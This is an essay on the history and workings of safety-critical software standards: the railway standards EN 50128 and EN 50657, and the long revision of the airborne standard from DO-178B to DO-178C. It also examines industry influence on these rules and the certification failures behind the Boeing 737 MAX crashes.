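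The second edition, CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2011), followed a decade later. SC 9XA added requirements for how companies organise their projects, who is competent to do what, and how they install and maintain software. It also updated the tables of techniques and added a section on tools, based on the new edition of IEC 61508. AdaCore's *CENELEC EN 50128*, a guide to the standard, explains that the 2001 edition had required certified compilers without making clear what that meant. The 2011 edition sorts tools by the harm that a fault in them could do:

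| Class | Effect of a faulty tool | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Affects neither the checks nor the final program | – |
| T2 | Could make a check give the wrong result | Test managers, code analysers |
| T3 | Could put an error into the final program | Compilers, code generators |

In the 2011 introduction, the subcommittee admits that there is no known way to prove that even moderately complex safety software is free of faults, especially faults in specification and design. The standard therefore makes much the same compromise as DO-178B and accepts evidence of a disciplined process in place of a measured failure rate.

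### A separate text for trains

Train makers often applied EN 50128, a signalling standard, to the software in their vehicles because no other standard fit better. In August 2017, CENELEC published a standard for this software, *Railways Applications* (EN 50657). It covers software on board rolling stock, such as the programs that control doors, brakes and traction, but excludes signalling equipment installed on trains, which remained with SC 9XA.

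The engineering reasons for a second standard were slight. According to a note in EN 50657, it was derived from EN 50128, and its requirements for SIL 1 to SIL 4 are equivalent to those of the 2011 edition. Software developed under EN 50128 also counted as compliant with EN 50657. The new standard did cover programmable chips and software with no safety role. But the two standards divided the field along the same line as CENELEC's subcommittees, with signalling under SC 9XA and on-board equipment under SC 9XB, and this is probably the main reason for the split. CENELEC merged both standards into EN 50716 in 2023.

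### How the technique tables work

A piece of railway software gets its safety integrity level (SIL) from a hazard analysis outside the software standard. According to *RAMS (EN 50126, EN 50716, EN 50129)*, a guide by the testing-tool supplier LDRA, engineers identify a hazard, decide how often they can tolerate it, and work out how often each function may fail. SIL 4 corresponds to less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, and SIL 3 allows ten times as many. Software that does not affect safety was SIL 0 in the software standard's 2011 edition and was later called "basic integrity".

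The developer then turns to the tables in Annex A, which give each technique a grade at each level:

| Grade | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Mandatory (M) | Use it |
| Highly recommended (HR) | Use it, or explain the choice of an alternative |
| Recommended (R) | Consider it; no explanation needed for leaving it out |
| No recommendation (–) | Decide freely |
| Not recommended (NR) | Avoid it, or explain why it is acceptable |

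For braking software at SIL 4, the tables grade formal methods "HR" (highly recommended). A supplier that uses the B method keeps the specification and proofs as evidence. The program that translates B into Ada falls into class T3, so the supplier must also show that the translator can be trusted. If the supplier prefers another method, it must explain why that method is adequate, and an independent assessor judges the explanation. For some stages, the tables list approved combinations of techniques, and a supplier that uses one need not justify leaving out other techniques.

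Ter Beek and colleagues describe formal methods as mandatory at the highest levels, but EN 50128 grades them HR (highly recommended). The difference mattered in the early 2000s, when RATP wanted every supplier on its metro renewal programme to use B. European procurement law prevented it from demanding a particular method, and EN 50128 allowed suppliers to rely on tests. RATP's tenders therefore asked for B or a method with "equivalent proving capacity". Some suppliers responded with semi-formal methods, which use mathematical models to check designs and generate code but do not prove the code correct.

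RATP decided to do the proofs itself, and from 2010 its engineers built mathematical models from the suppliers' finished software and tried to prove the safety properties. Bonvoisin reports that they found unsafe bugs every time, after the suppliers' own validation had missed them. RATP had promoted proof for two decades, and Bonvoisin does not say how many bugs there were or how serious they were. Even so, the finding suggests that a supplier could follow an accepted process and still deliver dangerous code. RATP caught the bugs before the software entered service because it had the expertise to look for them, which few customers would have.

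In the 2011 edition, the tables also require the same techniques at SIL 1 as at SIL 2, and the same at SIL 3 as at SIL 4. A developer can therefore go from SIL 3 to SIL 4, where the target failure rate is ten times stricter, without using any additional software techniques.

### How a new method gets in

To include a new technique in the tables, the committee must describe it, add a row and agree on a grade for each level. The national committees then vote on the whole revised text. If the technique works well in practice, a later edition can raise its grade. Until the technique is listed, a developer can still use it as an alternative to a listed one, but must persuade an assessor that it is as good.

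Model checking entered the standard by a quicker route, though it still took some thirty years. This automatic method, which researchers developed in the early 1980s, explores every state a system model can reach and looks for one that breaks a safety rule. SC 9XA listed it in the 2011 edition as one of the formal methods, alongside B and eight others, so it came under a row that already had an "HR" at SIL 3 and SIL 4.

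Aviation's committee left more of this choice to developers, who can propose a new way to meet an objective before any committee has graded it. But the two approaches overlap. DO-178B prescribes MC/DC at level A, and the clauses of EN 50128 also have objectives. Aviation's committee later wrote a supplement on formal methods because the objectives alone had left developers unsure how to get credit for a proof.

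### Artificial intelligence in the older tables

The same tables contained a row for "artificial intelligence – fault correction" long before anyone proposed using neural networks to spot obstacles on the track. This meant software that would detect a fault during operation, reason about it and choose a response, which promised more flexibility than a fixed set of reactions. EN 50128 graded the technique "not recommended" from SIL 1 to SIL 4. IEC 61508 was slightly more lenient, making no recommendation at SIL 1 and advising against the technique only at higher levels (Milburn and Erskine, 2019).

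The tables give no reasons for individual grades. Milburn and Erskine note that the railway standards assumed mostly deterministic systems. An assessor reviews software before it enters service, so if the software can work out new responses afterwards, the assessor's evidence may no longer describe what is running on the train. The tables also discouraged dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges itself during operation, and the same concern probably explains both grades.

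The row covered one narrow use of AI, and its grade of "not recommended" was not a ban. It left open whether an engineer could train a model, freeze it, test it and install it as a fixed program. But the standard offered little other guidance to a supplier who wanted to use machine learning in a safety function, and the grade was discouraging. EN 50716 later widened the row to cover machine learning by name.

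### Certainty against delay

Critics of technique lists argue that they keep practice from changing. The ten years between the editions of EN 50128 partly support this, because a method that matured in 2002 could not be added to the standard's tables until 2011. In the meantime, its users had to justify it for each project, while competitors using older methods could cite the tables.

The lists do help companies that cannot afford a long argument with an assessor. A small supplier can see what SIL 4 will require and estimate the cost before it bids. It can also buy tools that have already been assessed. LDRA advertises that two TÜV organisations (German inspection bodies) have certified its tools under EN 50128. Assessors also benefit because they can hold different suppliers to the same list. This evidence does not show how many small firms entered the market because of the lists, and the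 companies that argue for the certainty the lists provide often sell the tools.

Formal methods are the best test of the two positions, and in their case the tables neither prevented change nor brought about much of it. The tables gave formal proof a high grade from the first edition, but suppliers could decline to use it. Making it mandatory in 2001 might have left customers with only two bidders. At the start of the Paris renewal programme only Alstom and Siemens used B, and Bonvoisin recalls that people with the right skills were hard to find until the mid-2000s.

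The criticism that the standard freezes practice is stronger for techniques with a poor grade. A supplier that uses one has to defend it to every assessor, so few suppliers will pay to try it in a safety function. Without such trials, the committee has little evidence for raising the grade.

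## The long revision of the airborne software standard, 1992 to 2013

Unlike the railway tables, DO-178B's objectives mostly left methods open, but they still needed new text as ways of writing software changed. After 1992, more programmers built programs out of "objects", more engineers generated code from diagrams, and mathematical proof became practical for larger programs. DO-178B banned none of these techniques, but its committee had pictured a different kind of program, and developers and officials often could not tell how its objectives applied. RTCA and EUROCAE responded with DO-178C, published 19 years after DO-178B.

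### Objects, models and proofs

Programmers in 1992 mostly divided a program into subprograms, each doing one job, and ran them in sequence. Hayhurst and Holloway write in *Considering Object Oriented Technology in Aviation Applications* that DO-178B's objectives largely reflect this approach. An engineer can trace a requirement to the subprogram that carries it out, test that subprogram, and then test it with others. Object-oriented programmers instead organise a program around the things it deals with, such as sensors or valves. They define each kind of thing as a class, which combines data with the operations on that data. The code for a single requirement may then be spread across many classes, which makes the requirement harder to trace.

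Inheritance causes a more serious difficulty. A programmer can define a class as a variant of an existing "parent" class, keeping some of its operations and replacing others. Rierson, in *Object-Oriented Technology (OOT) in Civil Aviation Projects*, gives the example of a "vehicle" class with a command to steer left. In a car, the command turns the wheel anticlockwise, and in a boat it pushes the tiller to the right. A line of code that steers "the vehicle" left could run either version, and the program selects one only when it reaches that line. Programmers call this dynamic dispatch. A reviewer cannot tell from the line which code will run, and once a test has run the line with a car, the line counts as covered even if nobody has tested it with a boat.

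Generating code from a model made requirements harder to separate from design. A diagram precise enough for a tool to turn into code serves as both the low-level requirements and the design, and a team might have no higher-level requirements to check it against. Suppose the flaps must lock above 180 knots, but an engineer enters 200 in the model. The tool produces code that locks them above 200. If the team also derives its tests from the model, the tests check for 200 and the program passes. AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?* adds that traceability became more complicated and that it was unclear what test coverage meant for a model.

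The question about formal proof was how much testing it could replace. DO-178B mentioned formal methods as an alternative, but AdaCore reports that there was no common understanding of how they fitted in with the other objectives. A developer could propose an alternative that met the "intent" of an objective, but Rushby (2011) points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that the standard does not spell out the intent of most objectives. His example is MC/DC, the coverage measure for level A, whose obvious purpose is thorough testing. Because the tests must come from the requirements and still exercise every branch of the code, MC/DC also forces engineers to write very detailed requirements and exposes code that no requirement calls for. A proof might replace the thorough testing and lose the other two benefits without anyone noticing.

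### Twelve years of stopgaps

An earlier joint committee tried to settle some of the questions in a clarification document, DO-248B. It contained 12 corrections, 76 answers to frequently asked questions and 15 discussion papers (Brosgol and Comar, 2010, *DO-178C*). The committee could use the document to explain DO-178B but not to add guidance, so it could not create an objective for dynamic dispatch.

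The Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), a group of officials from several countries who try to keep their policies aligned, published position papers, including some on object orientation. For many projects, though, officials and applicants negotiated the answer. The FAA recorded its concerns and the applicant's response in an "issue paper" for that project, and European officials used a similar document called a certification review item. Watrous, then RTCA's president, wrote in 2005 that the FAA had to judge the safety of systems developed from models case by case.

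Each such agreement applied to a single project, so the next company to use the technique could not rely on it and might meet an official with other views. The FAA later conceded, in *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013), that DO-178B did not adequately address some areas and that applicants could misread its ambiguities and miss some objectives. George Romanski of the verification company Verocel said in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Upgrade to DO-178B certification* that a revision would help to make use of the standard more uniform. Brosgol and Comar wanted to reduce the subjective judgements left to designated engineering representatives, the company employees and consultants who check compliance on the FAA's behalf. Many of these representatives were not experts in programming languages. All this evidence comes from people who took part. Apparently no one has systematically compared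 the agreements, so it is unclear how often similar designs were treated differently.

The stopgap for object-oriented software was more ambitious. Boeing, Honeywell, Goodrich and Rockwell Collins had drafted joint guidelines to reduce the risk each faced in certifying such software. In 2001 the FAA and NASA joined representatives of that project to extend the work to the whole industry. By the time Hayhurst and Holloway wrote, after the second workshop in March 2003, the group had collected 96 separate concerns through its website and workshops. Participants at that workshop disagreed about whether they needed a handbook. Some thought DO-178B was sufficient and wondered whether every new method would require its own handbook, while others, including some regulators, wanted the clarification.

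They did produce a handbook, dated October 2004. A draft of its best-practice volume, *Volume 3* (2004), carried a notice that it was not FAA policy or guidance. Hayhurst and Holloway expected it to influence approvals anyway. Developers therefore had a text that officials would probably consult, but no assurance that following it would satisfy them.

Few airborne systems used object orientation in those years. Hayhurst and Holloway attribute this to safety concerns, uncertainty about compliance and the industry's general conservatism, so the gap in the standard was only one cause. Aviation may not have lost much by waiting. Hayhurst and Holloway found few studies that compared object orientation with other methods. In two of these studies, structured methods were easier for novices to apply or for clients to understand.

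### The committee's instructions

In autumn 2004 RTCA brought together software specialists from the United States and Europe, who agreed after three days that DO-178B needed an update. RTCA and EUROCAE approved a joint committee that December. The committee, called SC-205 by RTCA and WG-71 by EUROCAE, first met in March 2005 and planned to deliver DO-178C in 2008.

*DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) reproduces the committee's 14-item terms of reference. The committee was to revise DO-178B and its clarification document, write guidance for particular technologies, record the rationale for each objective, and work through a spreadsheet of known problems. It was also to align the result with DO-278, a sister standard for ground-based systems such as air traffic control. Under separate directives, it had to keep the objectives independent of any technology and remain compatible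 with DO-178B, and the whole revision was to proceed "without raising the bar".

One of the committee's directives was originally to "strive to minimize changes to the existing text". Some members objected from the start. Michael Holloway of NASA wrote to the committee's email forum in April 2005 that other countries were moving towards standards that require an argument that the system is safe. He warned that minimal change would leave DO-178C mostly prescriptive. That August, Martyn Thomas of the software company Praxis went further. He thought the link between a development process and the properties of the finished system was too weak to justify confidence. He wanted certification to depend on mathematically sound arguments about the system itself.

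The committee chose what Brosgol and Comar call "minor surgery". In 2010 they understood its reasons to be that software certified to level A had caused no deaths in commercial aviation, and that other industries had mixed experience with safety arguments, which tended to cover hazards one at a time although most accidents have several causes. The first reason is open to Graydon and Holloway's objection that the safety record proves little about the standard, but it explains why the committee was reluctant to risk a new approach. After many procedural discussions, the committee eventually reworded the directive to allow whatever changes current practice and emerging trends required.

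Seven subgroups did the drafting, each with an American and a European chair. Four dealt with tools, models, object orientation and formal methods. Of the other three, one integrated the documents, one handled the list of issues and the rationale, and one covered ground systems and safety. The full committee met twice a year, alternating between the United States and Europe. Anyone could attend, and some meetings drew more than 200 people, though about 110 took part regularly in 2009. Brosgol and Comar describe the rule for accepting a text as "almost-unanimity", which gave a determined minority considerable power to delay a text.

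### Three years late

Progress was slow. In *procedural vs object oriented*, a newsgroup post written during a committee meeting in Los Angeles, Amey (2006) said the object-orientation subgroup looked during breaks as if it was finding the work hard. In October 2008, when the committee had once hoped to be finishing, a progress report by Jaffe, Busser and colleagues (2008) still proposed changes to the standard's conceptual basis. A slide in Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012) shows the planned finish moving from 2008 to 2010 and then 2011.

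Tom Ferrell, a consultant who had helped draft the terms of reference, called the committee "fundamentally broken" in *Perspectives* and said it needed new leadership (Ferrell, 2008). He feared that its documents would be unusable, raise the cost of compliance and perhaps make flying less safe.

Ferrell's main example was DO-278. The full committee had voted repeatedly to merge it with DO-178, so that the same rules would cover software in the air and on the ground. RTCA's programme management committee overruled the vote at the urging of SC-205's own chair. According to Ferrell, its FAA members argued that suppliers of ground systems were less mature and might not manage the stricter airborne objectives. He replied that less mature suppliers need stricter rules. Pothon attributes the decision to some companies' worries about side effects on projects already using DO-278. The two accounts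 are compatible, and in both, concern about whether existing suppliers could cope decided the scope of a safety standard.

DO-178C and its companion documents carry the date 13 December 2011. EUROCAE's versions followed on 1 January 2012.

### A fixed core and separate supplements

The committee kept the core text neutral and put the guidance on each technique into a separate supplement. Each supplement gives extra guidance and lists the objectives that a developer must add, change or drop when using the technique. Developers who do not use the technique can ignore its supplement. A developer who uses two techniques on a project must apply both supplements together with the core text, and explain in the certification plan which objectives from each document apply to which piece of software.

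| Subject | RTCA number | EUROCAE number |
|---|---|---|
| Core text | DO-178C | ED-12C |
| Answers, discussion papers and rationale | DO-248C | ED-94C |
| Ground-based systems | DO-278A | ED-109A |
| Software tools | DO-330 | ED-215 |
| Models | DO-331 | ED-218 |
| Object orientation | DO-332 | ED-217 |
| Formal methods | DO-333 | ED-216 |

Pothon's paper swaps the European numbers for models and formal methods. The pairs in the table are those that EASA and the FAA recognise.

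The railway committee needed a new edition to add a technique to its tables, but RTCA and EUROCAE can in principle publish another supplement without revising the core document or the existing supplements.

The core itself changed modestly. Among other changes, it now covers "parameter data items", which are files of settings that change what a program does without changing its code. It assigns these files the same level as the software that reads them. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, classes most of the revisions to the core as "moderate". The basic concepts stayed the same, but an official would have something new to check.

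DO-331 addresses the missing layer of requirements for models. Brosgol and Comar, describing the draft, explain that engineers must develop the model from higher-level requirements. In the flaps example, a written requirement would specify 180 knots, and a test based on it would reveal that the model used 200 instead.

DO-333 allows proof to replace some testing. In the draft, a method counts as formal analysis only if it is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when the property might be false. It may still raise false alarms, which waste time but do not hide errors. A developer can use a proof about the source code as evidence that the compiled code meets its low-level requirements, if further analysis shows that the property still holds after compilation. A proof cannot show how the software behaves on the hardware, so tests on the hardware remain necessary. The subgroup's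 slides, *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), list the successful use of formal methods in other industries and their recognition in standards such as IEC 61508 among the reasons for writing the supplement.

Tools are covered in a separate document, DO-330, which companies in other industries can also use. DO-178B had distinguished tools that could insert an error from tools that could only miss one. DO-330 splits off a third case, in which a developer relies on a tool's result to skip some other step. For example, a tool might check that no subprogram calls itself, since such calls can make a program run out of memory. The developer might then remove the code that guards against running out of memory. If the tool is wrong, the program no longer has that protection. For level A software, a tool that could insert an error needs the strictest of five qualification levels,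 TQL-1. A tool whose result justifies skipping another step needs TQL-4, and one that could only miss an error needs TQL-5.

### How DO-332 changes an objective

Suppose a program has a parent class called "altitude source", which must return the aircraft's height in feet at any altitude. A barometric version meets this requirement. A programmer then adds a version for a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a signal off the ground. It works only up to 2,500 feet and returns zero above that.

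This design could pass under the core text alone. The radio altimeter meets its own requirements, including the requirement to return zero. Another line in the program gets the height from "the altitude source", and a test runs that line with the barometric version. But at 30,000 feet, the same line might call the radio version, receive zero and treat the aircraft as if it were on the ground.

DO-332 adds an objective that catches this. In the draft that Brosgol and Comar quote, the developer must "Verify that all type substitutions are safe by testing or formal analysis." The criterion for safety is the computer scientist Barbara Liskov's principle that if a property q(x) is provable for every object x of a type T, then q(y) should be true for every object y of a subtype S. Here, T is the altitude source, S is the radio altimeter, and q is giving the right height at any altitude. The radio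 altimeter lacks this property, so the substitution is unsafe.

The draft gave developers three ways to meet the objective:

- prove that each subclass can safely replace its parent;
- run all of the parent's tests on every subclass that can replace it; or
- find each line that could call several versions of an operation, and test that line with every version.

The number of tests depends on the program. If the parent class has 30 tests and four subclasses, the second method takes another 120 tests. If 200 lines could call any of the five versions, the third method takes at least 1,000 tests, but with only three such lines it takes as few as 15. The radio altimeter fails the parent's test at 30,000 feet under the second method. The programmer could then change the parent's specified result to "a height or a signal that none is available", and check that every part of the program that reads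 a height can handle the signal.

AdaCore confirms that the published supplement includes an objective on substitution. A general text would have struggled to cover the problem, because the older objectives call for code that meets its requirements and tests that exercise it, and the faulty design could satisfy both. Writing the missing objective took knowledge of how inheritance goes wrong.

### Recognition by the authorities

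The FAA recognised DO-178C on 19 July 2013, 19 months after publication, whereas it had recognised DO-178B within six weeks. EASA recognised DO-178C on 12 September 2013, with effect from January 2014. Manufacturers had waited almost nine years since the experts' meeting in autumn 2004 for a text they could rely on, or about twelve years, counting from the start of the FAA and NASA project on object orientation in 2001.

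Part of the delay after publication came from consultation. EASA's *Explanatory Note to Decision 2013/026/R* (2013) records 122 comments from 19 parties on its proposal, many about the transition for already approved software. EASA also compared recognizing the revised standard with doing nothing, which would have meant continuing to negotiate newer methods with each applicant. It rated the two options as equally safe and preferred recognition because the old text no longer matched the state of the art. Yet EASA predicts in the note's summary that the change will increase safety. The comparison of options is more detailed and probably the better guide. It suggests that officials had been managing the risks of the new techniques adequately, if laboriously, through individual agreements.

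The FAA accepted parts of the new documents only with added conditions. DO-331 lets developers simulate a model for some checks they would otherwise make by review or testing. The FAA added that developers who combine simulation with tests should show that the combination detects every error that testing on the target hardware alone could detect. It set a matching condition for reviews. An authority that adopts an industry standard can tighten it this way without waiting for the committee.

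Rushby considers aviation's slow, consensus-driven revisions fast enough for aircraft, whose generations are 10 or 20 years apart, but notes that methods of writing software change much faster. The history of DO-178C supports both points. He could find no crash in passenger service that investigators had attributed to software error, so the delay did no visible harm to safety. Its main drawbacks were that negotiations had to be repeated and that some projects avoided a technique because nobody could say how to get it approved.

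### What the committee left open

The committee had meant to write the rationale for each objective early, so that members could use it to settle arguments about the core text. Pothon reports that the rationale came too late for that and ended up in DO-248C as an aid to readers. The committee therefore debated changes to the objectives without an agreed statement of each objective's purpose. Rushby found the same gap in the rules on alternative methods.

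Some errors also remained. The committee dropped the separate level D objectives for producing low-level requirements and source code. Members later noticed that at least two other level D objectives could still depend on these items, including one on being able to regenerate the software from the archive. They had already approved the core text, so they left the inconsistency in place and explained it in DO-248C. The core text also uses "compiling, linking and loading data" for both the instructions given to the tools and the tools' output, and Pothon advises developers to avoid the phrase in their plans.

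On other points, the supporting document discourages what the core text allows. Under the core text, a developer may write a single level of requirements instead of separate high-level and low-level ones. European authorities disliked this because gaps are harder to find when one step covers so much. They initiated an answer in DO-248C that advises against it, but the core text does not mention their objection.

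Tammy Reeve, who was co-secretary of the models subgroup, thinks the hardest part for people who already know DO-178B is combining the supplements with the core. In Patmos Engineering's *DO-178C Introduction*, she adds that objectives without examples of how to meet them leave much unclear, especially for newcomers. Reeve sells training in the standard, but the difficulty of combining the texts follows from its design. The committee gave each technique its own text, so a project that uses models, objects and proofs together must work out for itself how the texts apply in combination.

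### How much the supplements are used

By about 2019, companies had completed many level A projects under DO-178C, according to John Mannarino, whose Canadian firm specialises in such work. He told Aviation Today's *Safety Critical Avionics Certification* that officials had already been applying the new documents' conditions in practice, and that the supplements made those conditions transparent. He thought the guidance on models was the least clear, probably because the committee had to balance so many interests. On this evidence, Ferrell's fear that the documents would be unusable did not come true, though Mannarino also called cost the biggest challenge with DO-178.

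This evidence doesn't show how many projects used each supplement, and an approval under DO-178C need not have involved any of them. Under the current European rules, which date from 2017, a developer may also keep using its DO-178B processes for new software if the processes have no known deficiencies and the developer has already used them for certified software at the same level or higher. If those processes include models, objects or proofs, EASA must have accepted them on an earlier project. A company that had negotiated a good agreement in the years of stopgaps could therefore keep using it and never apply the matching supplement. Companies new to a technique had more reason to use the supplements, since they had no earlier agreement to rely on.

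The committee also hoped that supplements would make later technologies easier to absorb. RTCA and EUROCAE set up the Forum for Aeronautical Software to look after the documents between revisions, but EUROCAE's *Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS)* lists only the original three supplements. When Collins Aerospace set out to certify a helicopter display with a multicore processor, whose cores can delay one another by competing for memory, it worked directly with the FAA and followed CAST-32A, another position paper from the certification authorities. A different committee took up machine learning in a separate document, ED-324, rather than in a fourth supplement.

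## How far industry shaped the aviation and railway rules

Companies wrote much of DO-178B, the aviation software standard that they then had to follow. Ferrell and Ferrell, in a commentary on the standard, describe it as "industry consensus opinion" on the best way to ensure safe software. Industry authorship alone does not amount to regulatory capture, and the documented cases in which commercial interests affected the wording are few and fairly mild. The worst failure, the Boeing 737 MAX, arose mainly when Boeing and the FAA were judging whether the aircraft complied.

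### Who sat on the committees and who paid

Most members of the DO-178B committee worked for manufacturers. Industry also holds most of the seats on EUROCAE's council, which approves new working groups and the publication of standards. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* lists 19 council members. Eight come from manufacturers and equipment suppliers such as Airbus, Safran and Thales, four from air traffic control providers, and four from public bodies or partnerships, including EASA. The other three come from an airline, a trade association and a consultancy, and none represents a passenger group or trade union.

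Membership fees provided 48% of EUROCAE's income in 2025 and a European Commission grant provided 28%. Most of the rest came from training and the sale of standards. EUROCAE has 12 staff, and about 5,000 experts contribute their time, so the experts' employers presumably pay for most of the drafting. These figures do not show who paid for DO-178B or DO-178C, but the experts on those committees also came mainly from companies.

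The railway standards do not name their drafters. CENELEC does not pay its experts, so suppliers and operators probably paid for much of the drafting too. Any influence they had must be inferred from the texts and from what happened when customers bought the software.

Regulators had fewer seats but could refuse to recognise a standard, attach conditions to it, or withhold approval from a product. In practice, the FAA shared some of this work with the companies. According to Rushby, checking compliance with DO-178B takes a vast amount of oversight. European authorities charge applicants for it, whereas the FAA does not and relies heavily on designated engineering representatives, many of whom work for the applicant. Rushby concedes that this can look like a conflict of interest. The case for it is that these engineers may know the system better than an outsider would, and that the FAA could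 not supply as many people itself.

### Cost, current projects and tool sales

The committee that wrote DO-178C had to update the standard "without raising the bar" because, according to Pothon, DO-178B already struck an appropriate balance between effort and confidence. Its directives required members to consider the economic impact of changes "without compromising system safety" and required changes to meet a documented need. Anyone who wanted a stricter rule therefore had to justify it. Manufacturers would welcome such instructions, but a cautious regulator might also choose them for a standard with a good safety record.

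Some requirements became stricter anyway. Rushby notes that DO-178C made it harder to get approval for verification tools whose results let a developer skip other work, and Pothon reports that developers must now examine compiler warnings in detail. But the committee also dropped some objectives at level D, where an error would have only slight effects. Overall, safety probably improved a little or stayed the same. The directives may still have discouraged members from proposing stricter rules, and the drafts would not show this.

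Industry's concerns had a clearer effect on the decision to keep DO-278, the standard for ground systems, separate from DO-178. The full committee voted to merge them, but companies worried about current projects and, in Ferrell's account, FAA members doubted that ground suppliers could manage stricter rules. These concerns outweighed the vote. This comes closer to capture than anything else in the revision. But Pothon also gives a technical reason for a separate text: ground systems use off-the-shelf software extensively. Most of the changes to DO-278 then brought it into line with DO-178C. Keeping the standards separate may have reduced safety somewhat, but neither Pothon nor Ferrell identifies an accident that a merger would have prevented.

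LDRA, by contrast, had a commercial interest in more testing because it sells software for measuring test coverage. It took part in both the DO-178B and DO-178C committees, and says its chief executive, Mike Hennell, was "instrumental" in adding several objectives on test measurement, including structural coverage. This claim comes from LDRA's marketing, so it may overstate Hennell's role. Measuring coverage exposes gaps in testing, so the objectives probably improved safety. But manufacturers paid for the extra work, and it left them less time to check whether the requirements were right.

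The railway standard EN 50128 recommended formal proof without requiring it, which suited suppliers that preferred testing. RATP later found unsafe bugs in suppliers' software, so safety may have suffered wherever a customer lacked RATP's expertise. But the draft of the general standard, IEC 61508, had already given proof the same grade, and there is no record of railway suppliers asking for a weaker grade.

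### What the accident record says about the software standard

If manufacturers had seriously weakened DO-178B, one would expect crashes in which the code failed to meet its requirements. In 2011, Rushby knew of no passenger crash ascribed to software error, though he did find one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents that involved software. The incident reports and anecdotal evidence suggested that essentially all such failures came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors.

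Rushby writes in *Aircraft Software Certification* that "DO-178B is about correctness, not safety", and a crash at Warsaw in 1993 shows the difference. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in wind and rain with too little weight on one side for the software to treat it as being on the ground. The software therefore held back the spoilers and thrust reversers that would have slowed the aircraft, as its requirements specified. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. Checking the code more thoroughly against those requirements would not have helped.

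The record is also weaker evidence for the standard than it looks. Let p be the probability that a program contains a fault that could make it unsafe, and f the probability that such a program fails in a given hour. The overall failure rate is then at most p × f. From the incidents, Rushby estimates that recent software may fail about once in 10 million hours, or more often. Aircraft makers also test whole systems extensively, which might keep f below one in 1,000. On those figures, p is about one in 10,000, since 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 is one in 10 million. Aviation's usual argument leaves out that testing, so p would have to be around one in a billion. Much of the good record may therefore be due to testing and to experienced companies, but Rushby cautions that companies do not publish the internal data that could confirm this or rule it out.

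Johnson and Holloway warn that it is often difficult to distinguish a requirements failure from a problem elsewhere in development. After almost any accident, someone can write down a requirement that would have prevented it. Still, the record contains no evidence that industry's part in drafting DO-178B led to code that crashed aircraft. Engineers seem to make the more serious errors earlier, when they decide what the software should do and how dangerous its failure would be.

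### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing made such an error on the 737 MAX, a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and were positioned differently, which affected its handling in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

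On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, shortly after it left Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots fought it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which also crashed, killing all 157 people on board. These details come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

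MCAS largely did what Boeing had specified. The first three safety issues in the FAA's (2020) conclusions on the aircraft were MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands, and how far it could move the stabiliser, all of which were design decisions. But House staff point out that MCAS broke Boeing's own guideline that it should not interfere objectionably with the pilots' flying. Whether the software "met its requirements" therefore depends on which requirements one means, as Johnson and Holloway's warning would suggest.

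The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examined the aircraft's certification. Its team came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, under an independent chair. It found that Boeing had rated an MCAS failure condition "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic", which limited its probability to one in 10 million. Boeing met this limit partly by counting a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range. This allowed MCAS itself to fail with a probability of one in 10,000, a thousand times the limit. The team considered this a non-standard use of the one-in-1,000 figure, which was intended for choosing flight tests.

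The rating mattered because aviation rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophic condition. If Boeing had rated the false activation of MCAS as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor.

The rating also depended on how the pilots would respond. Boeing assumed they would recognise a false activation within one second and react within another three. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move only a little over one degree in those four seconds. The team found no studies that supported the FAA guidance behind these times. House staff reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing also treated repeated activations as no worse than one, because it assumed the pilots would correct the aircraft's trim after each.

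Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres. During flight tests it extended the system to low speeds, and in March 2016 its managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at those speeds. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E of the software's requirements, but the review team found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C, which covered only high speeds.

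The FAA initially let Boeing's delegated organisation accept about 40% of the 737 MAX project's certification plans, and handed over more as the work went on. It kept the safety documents for MCAS at first, then delegated those too. Boeing's organisation had about 1,500 people. The FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers, and covered five Boeing aircraft families. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

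Boeing also made MCAS harder to notice. The House committee found minutes of a 2013 meeting at which employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing engineer authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan. Within hours of the 2016 redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who consented did not know about the redesign. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the employees authorised to act for the FAA who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

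### Compliance, deception and capture

The two investigations explain the FAA's weak oversight differently. House staff call it the "pernicious result of regulatory capture". The international team describes an understaffed office that received information about MCAS in fragments, and says extensive delegation need not compromise safety if oversight is adequate.

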